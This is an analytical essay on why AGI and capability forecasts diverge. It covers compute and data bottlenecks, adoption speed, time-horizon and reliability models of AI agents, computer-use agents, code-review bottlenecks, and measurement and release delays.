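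How far slower compute growth pushes back a forecast depends on whether better algorithms can make up for the missing chips. Suppose a milestone is four years away when training compute grows 4.3-fold a year and algorithms improve sixfold. If compute growth fell to 2.5-fold and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the milestone would be 4.8 years away. Cunningham and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which the best algorithms work only at a large enough scale, so algorithmic progress can't outpace compute. In that case, the same slowdown would put the milestone 6.4 years away. Neither delay would push it to 2050, and even at 2.5-fold a year, compute grows nearly a hundredfold in five years.

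Anthropic's experience supports the shorter delay, since it trained most of its 2026 models with less than a ninth of the computation estimated for Astra. But training is only part of the research that needs chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, with most of the rest going to experiments. Customers also compete for the same chips, and *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Newer chips make it possible to run more agents. Li estimates that the capacity to run them grew 4.6-fold in a year, nearly twice as much as raw computing power. A company could therefore have plenty of AI researchers and too few chips for them to test their ideas on. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*,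 Naam (2026) doubts that large groups of agents working in parallel bring dramatic gains. OpenAI's use of 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem is a strong counterexample, but it comes from a field where agents can check one another's work without running a costly experiment.

Politics may restrict the supply further. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

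Even with enough chips, AI may help with some parts of building models far more than others. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper. The total cost falls by 45%. Making that process free would cut the total by only 50%, and progress would then stall until AI could improve the other one. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and from outside it could look just like the start of an intelligence explosion.

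Data may be another limit. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, used up to $100,000 of computing to compare public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the improvement came from better ways of filtering text and generating artificial examples, which an AI could take over if it could replace machine-learning researchers. But data about how experienced people do their jobs may be much harder to produce this way.

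In a July 2026 note for METR, two of the paper's authors reviewed these limits and did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They could not rule out an "extended and rapid acceleration". That is a fair objection to treating bottlenecks as proof of a late date, but it does not predict an early one. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Erdil's current estimate is similar. He gives a 10–20% chance that within three years AI could achieve something like ten years of progress in six months on a fixed pool of chips.

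### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow adoption in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people and organisations to change how they work. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and production to suit the motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that many of these barriers to adoption may remain even if the models get better.

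Executives' reports on productivity fit this view. In a 2026 survey of over 5,000 executives, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percent a year.

Revenue and use have grown much faster. OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $100 billion by July 2026. That is only about 0.1% of the world economy, but AI companies' revenue has typically about tripled each year. At that rate it would pass 1% in just over two years, and 10% in a little over four. Revenue also understates the benefit, because many users would want far more than the subscription price to give up their chatbot. In the October 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart reports that near-daily use of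 AI has more than doubled, and that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster than for any earlier transformative technology. Most firms, however, have yet to see AI's effects in their results.

Smith, who writes Noahpinion, thinks AGI "is certainly here" and that the world "remains much the same". Whether or not he is right about AGI, the two statements are compatible, because slow adoption can delay a system's effects without delaying the system itself. None of the milestones that AI Impacts, LEAP and Altman forecast requires wide use, but Cotra's "transformative AI" does, because it is defined by the size of its impact. Slow adoption could also delay AGI indirectly if disappointing sales left companies unable to pay for more chips, but sales have not disappointed so far.

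Slow adoption could be evidence about AGI dates if it results from the models' limited ability. In 2025 Patel argued that large companies had not rebuilt their work around AI because the models couldn't learn a job as a new employee does, not because managers were stodgy. If he was right, weak productivity figures reflect that missing ability, and firms will adopt AI quickly once it can learn this way, because they won't have to reorganize their work to use it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the figures could stay weak for years after AGI arrives. New companies could help settle this. A firm founded in 2026 should be able to run with far fewer people than its established rivals if old habits are the obstacle, but it will need nearly as many if the obstacle is the models' ability.

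### Direction and speed

The philosopher Dan Williams takes a position between the camps in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). He is sceptical of three claims: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world shortly afterwards. This is partly because they predict the largest and fastest change in history, which would need very strong evidence. But he finds no decisive argument against them. At most, he thinks, the sceptics' arguments show that progress will be slower and more uneven than the enthusiasts expect, not that it will lead to a different outcome. He also considers some forms of scepticism irresponsible, including claims that AI can't do things it plainly can and confident predictions that deep learning is about to hit a wall.

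Events since 2025 support that distinction. Skeptics were wrong that AI could not do original mathematics and that reasoning models would bring only a brief spurt of progress. Their remaining claims are about what happens after AI takes over most AI research, and these are untested because no company has reached that point. Williams's appeal to caution also has a mixed record. Superforecasters followed much the same rule when they gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Mathematical Olympiad gold, which it later won.

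Even if each remaining obstacle looks surmountable, together they could justify a late date. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the difficulty of continual learning delays AGI until the late 2030s, and the same chance for each of two other obstacles, poor transfer and shortages of chips and data. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one causes such a delay is 66%. Kokotajlo, however, expects fully automated research to remove AI's other limitations fairly quickly, which means that the obstacles would mostly persist or disappear together. If they were perfectly correlated, the chance of a long delay would be only 30%. Two forecasters can therefore agree about each obstacle and still have medians a decade apart.

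## Why the date of a specific capability is hard to predict

Forecasters can agree on how fast AI is improving and still predict dates years apart for the same ability. They can use the trend to project what level AI will reach by a certain year, but to predict when AI will have a specific ability, they also have to estimate what level that ability requires. Nobody can measure the required level until an AI has the ability.

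### Where a trend crosses a threshold

If a quantity such as the time horizon doubles every D months, the wait for an ability is

D × log₂(level required / level today).

Each factor-of-two error in the estimate of the required level therefore shifts the predicted date by D. The table uses both the recent doubling time from Kinniment and colleagues and METR's long-run doubling time.

| Error in the required level | Doublings | Date error at 3.6 months each | Date error at 7 months each |
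|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1 | 4 months | 7 months |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 12 months | 23 months |
| 30-fold | 4.9 | 18 months | 34 months |
| 100-fold | 6.6 | 24 months | 47 months |

A 30-fold error is easy to make. Naam's estimates of the gap between benchmark horizons and real work at OpenAI and Google were all larger than that, and the path in the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 110 times too high by the same comparison. Forecasters can also err in the other direction, and those who expected to wait decades for a Millennium problem to be solved probably overestimated what solving one required.

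Uncertainty about the pace makes the date even harder to predict. A forecaster who thinks an ability is 5 to 10 doublings away, each taking 3.6 to 7 months, would estimate that it will arrive in 18 to 70 months, before accounting for other sources of error.

When a capability grows fast, a large error in its forecast level becomes a modest error in the date. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had thought an eight-hour horizon possible by August 2025. GPT-5 fell 1.8 doublings short, which is eight months at that year's pace, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached eight hours about six months after GPT-5. Cotra's January forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, which she soon raised to more than 100. A fourfold error is only two doublings, so at the recent pace her first forecast was about seven months behind the revised one.

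### Scores that look flat

Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-curve, as FrontierMath's did, because steady improvement multiplies a model's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). If the odds double every two months from a start of 1%, the scores are:

| Month | 0 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1% | 4% | 7% | 14% | 39% | 72% | 91% |

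In month 6, a forecaster who drew a straight line through the scores so far would expect a score of 18% in month 16. The model actually scores 72%, although its underlying rate of improvement hasn't changed.

The same curve that makes a benchmark score seem to take off also makes the last few points slow. Going from 90% to 95% roughly doubles the odds of success, as does going from 2% to 4% (Todd's example) or from 10% to 20%. *AI 2027* wrongly expected scores on SWE-Bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, which would have taken slightly more than one doubling of the odds.

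Forecasters can correct for the curve by extrapolating the odds instead of the score, but the correction works badly when scores are near zero, which is when they need it most. On a test of 50 problems, one lucky guess could raise a score from 2% to 4% and look like a doubling of ability, while a model that is improving quickly could score zero several times in a row.

Progress is even harder to see on tasks with many steps. If a task has ten steps and an error in any of them ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes 11% of such tasks. At 90% per step it finishes 35%, and at 99% it finishes 90%.

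### How often an agent has to succeed

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, turned this idea into a model of METR's results. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long a person would take. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is then

p = (1/2)^(t/h).

This is the formula for radioactive decay, and h is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work, which is why an AI that can do a one-day task can't do a two-day task as reliably by doing two one-day tasks in a row.

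The model also gives the horizon at any other level of reliability. The 80% horizon is h × ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about a third of h. If all horizons grow at the same rate, each of them reaches a given length some time after the 50% horizon does:

| Reliability | Horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | Delay at 7 months a doubling | Delay at 3.6 months a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3 | 11 months | 6 months |
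| 90% | 1/7 | 19 months | 10 months |
| 99% | 1/70 | 3.6 years | 22 months |
| 99.9% | 1/700 | 5.5 years | 34 months |

Each further "nine" of reliability takes another 3.3 doublings, or nearly two years at the slower pace. Two forecasters who expect the same horizons could therefore give dates four years apart for a useful agent, because one has in mind a research assistant and the other a payroll clerk, which must be more reliable.

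Ord's curve fitted METR's original data about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two, though he did not test this formally. Measured 80% horizons have been less than a third of the 50% horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. GPT-5's were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*), a ratio of less than a fifth. For Opus 4.6 the ratio was around a tenth.

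In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the assumption of a constant rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more general curve, the Weibull distribution, which replaces t/h in the formula with (t/h)^k. A k of 1 gives Ord's original model, and a lower k means that the risk of failure per minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found a k below 1 for every model, usually around 0.6. For a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the two versions give very different results at high reliability:

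| Reliability | Horizon if the failure rate is constant | Horizon if k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 hours | 6 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |

The failure rate could fall even if agents don't get more careful as they go. Ord pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would have the same effect, because the agent fails the hard ones early and mostly easy ones are left. METR found that GPT-5 always solved some tasks of a given length and never solved others, which suggests that this is at least part of the explanation.

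People's results fit a k of about 0.37. If a person and an agent with a k of 0.6 had the same 50% horizon, the person would finish 22% of tasks eight times that long and the agent 9%. With a constant failure rate, either would finish less than half a percent. But the person would also fail more of the very short tasks, so a lower k isn't always better. People may be better at catching their own mistakes, though combining results from strong and weak workers could also produce some of the difference.

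Nobody knows the 99% horizon of any current model. Hamilton found that METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull but gives a 99% horizon 20 times higher. That gap is 4.3 doublings, so choosing between two curves that fit almost equally well can move a forecast date by 16 months at the recent pace and by two and a half years at the old one. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. For example, even a perfect agent would score only 99% if one task in a hundred were impossible as written.

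How reliable an AI must be to do a job depends largely on how much effort it takes to check its work. OpenAI's model solved about 9% of the open mathematics problems it tried, which was a major success because a wrong proof does little harm once someone has spotted it. An agent that fails half the time still cuts a person's workload by 40% if checking its work takes a tenth as long as doing it, but it saves nothing if checking takes half as long.

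### Agents that operate a computer

Agents that use a screen, mouse and keyboard as a person does are a good test of these ideas, because forecasters predicted early on when they would arrive and companies have since sold several versions. OpenAI released the first widely known one, Operator, in January 2025. It scored 38% on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks on which people score about 72%.

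*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, forecast that by mid-2025 companies would be advertising better agents as personal assistants that could order a burrito or add up a month's expenses, and that would ask before buying anything. It predicted that these agents would score 65% on OSWorld but would also bungle tasks and struggle to attract many users, and that the best ones would cost hundreds of dollars a month.

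The description was very good. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with an animation of it booking a trip on Expedia, and Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that it did struggle to gain widespread use. Models reached the predicted score a little late. On a corrected version of the test, Anthropic reported 61% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September and 66% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November. In March 2026 OpenAI reported 75% for GPT-5.4, which is above the human score.

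Judged by OSWorld, AI matched people at using a computer that spring, but the product that most resembles the advertised assistant came later. OpenAI launched its Dots agents in September 2026 for its more expensive plans and opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December, according to Fortune. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, without waiting for a request.

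| What counts as "AI can use a computer" | Date |
|---|---|
| A company releases an agent that clicks and types | January 2025 |
| An agent scores 65% on OSWorld | November 2025 |
| An agent beats the human score on OSWorld | Early 2026 |
| A $20 plan includes an agent that acts unprompted | December 2026 |

A forecast of any month from January 2025 to December 2026 would have been about right under some definition of the capability. Stricter definitions have not yet been met. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra still failed 59% of the tasks on AutomationBench, which tests professional work.

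Reliability explains much of the gap between the rows. An agent that completes 75% of separate errands completes five in a row only 24% of the time. Even at 99%, an agent that makes two purchases a day gets one wrong about every seven weeks, and the mistake affects the user's bank account instead of a test file.

To do office work, an agent also has to read the screen, choose the right control, remember what the user wants, notice when something has gone wrong and stop before doing damage. It won't be ready until the last of these five skills is good enough, and forecasters who consider each skill separately tend to overlook how much that matters. If each skill has an 80% chance of being good enough by the end of 2028, and the chances are independent, the chance that all five will be is 33%. Each would need an 87% chance for the combined chance to reach 50%. Better models usually improve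 several skills together, which raises the combined chance, but it can never exceed the chance for the weakest skill.

### From the benchmark to the workplace

AI agents are strongest at software, so good scores should turn into finished work soonest there. Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) tested this in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, using records from 718 firms that covered about 700,000 workers from January 2021 to March 2026. They compared firms that adopted AI coding tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all, assuming the groups would otherwise have changed in similar ways.

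Firms that adopted coding agents produced 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more batches of code for review. Their finished output, measured by completed tasks and projects, rose so little that the increase could have been chance. Chen and Stratton could rule out a rise of more than 12%. They also found no sign that tasks had become bigger, which would have hidden a real gain.

The extra code piled up in review. Reviews took longer, drew more comments and sent more of the code back for changes. Ars Technica reported this finding in October, in an article quoted in Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026). A November version of the study extends the data to August 2026, and Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reads it as further support for a review bottleneck.

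A May working paper from MIT and Wharton found a much larger gap. It combined public data from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with internal Microsoft records. Autocomplete tools raised the amount of code developers submitted for review by about 40%, and adding chat assistants brought the increase to 140% (Quartz, 2026). With autonomous agents, developers wrote 741% more lines of code but released only 20% more software, according to Hyrax's *Code Writes Itself. Review Doesn't. The MIT/Wharton Numbers* (2026).

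The two studies differ widely on how much code agents add, perhaps partly because Chen and Stratton count everyone at a firm that adopts the tools, including people who rarely use them. In both, finished software grows far less than code. In the simplest model of a bottleneck, AI speeds up only the writing of code. If code then grew to 8.4 times its earlier amount and releases to 1.2 times, writing code must have been only 19% of the work of a release. Even writing code instantly would raise releases by at most 23% in total.

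Automated tests also miss some of what reviewers look for. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) describes METR's finding that software maintainers reject AI-written code that has passed SWE-Bench's tests. The code often ignored a project's style and standards or handled its more complicated logic badly. A forecaster who assumed that AI would replace programmers once it reached a certain test score would have predicted the replacement too early.

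None of this shows when the gap will close. Researchers quoted in Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* expect better AI to relieve the human bottlenecks too. If agents learn to review code as well as they write it, several years of improvement in writing code could show up in finished software within months, but it could take much longer if firms insist that a person approve every change, however good the agents are.

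### Release, measurement and price

Forecasts can be wrong for reasons that have little to do with how capable AI is, such as companies holding some models back. Outsiders who extend a trend through public models start from out-of-date data. If the best internal model is four months ahead, their date for when an ability first exists will be four months late, even if the rest of the forecast is perfect.

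Even a public model can have a capability by the forecast date and not be counted, because nobody has measured it. METR says its chart isn't a complete record of the strongest models. Testing one usually takes at least a week or two, and METR skips some. In May 2026 its list of recent models without a time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. When horizons double every 3.6 months, the longest horizon grows by almost half during a two-month delay in measurement. Later corrections can also change whether a forecast counts as correct. METR first gave Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 14 and a half hours, then fixed a statistical mistake in March, and the figure is now 12 hours. A forecast that a model would reach 14 hours by the end of February would have been judged correct before the fix and wrong after it.

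The same formula applies to the price threshold. A system that did all the work at 40 times the human cost would need its cost to halve three times to meet LEAP's limit of five times the human cost. If the cost halved every four months, the system would qualify as AGI under LEAP's definition a year after it could do the work.

Governments or companies could also slow development deliberately. At the recent pace of progress, a six-month pause would shift a date about as much as a threefold error in the required level. The probability of a pause is much harder to estimate, because it depends on elections, accidents and what rival companies do, which no benchmark tracks.

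### Forecasts that hold up better

Forecasts of a level on a given date avoid the threshold problem, and a wrong growth rate causes less error in them when the date is near. If one forecaster assumes a doubling every 3.6 months and another every seven months, their predictions differ by a factor of less than two after six months and by a factor of 29 after three years.

Broad averages are steadier than single measures. Overall progress was somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*, but individual measures varied widely around that average. SWE-Bench Verified lagged far behind the scenario, while revenue grew faster. Todd notes that by September 2026 the scenario's leading company had revenue of $38 billion a year, while the real leader, Anthropic, had about $65 billion. A forecaster who relied on only one of these measures would have misjudged the scenario as a whole. Averaging doesn't reduce errors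 that all the measures share, such as misjudging whether the post-2024 trend would last.

Growth rates are also more robust than levels, as ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of time horizons showed. METR's data is therefore better evidence of whether AI is speeding up than of which jobs it can do.

Ranges are more useful than single dates if they are wide enough. Todd predicted that METR's 80% horizon would be about six hours at the end of 2026, with a range of roughly five to nine, when most forecasters expected three. In October he thought his forecast was on track. Cotra gave a 60% chance that the 50% horizon would end the year between 15 and 40 hours, but within two months she no longer believed it. Her range spanned 1.4 doublings, or about five months of progress at the recent pace, which allowed for some measurement error but hardly any change in the trend.
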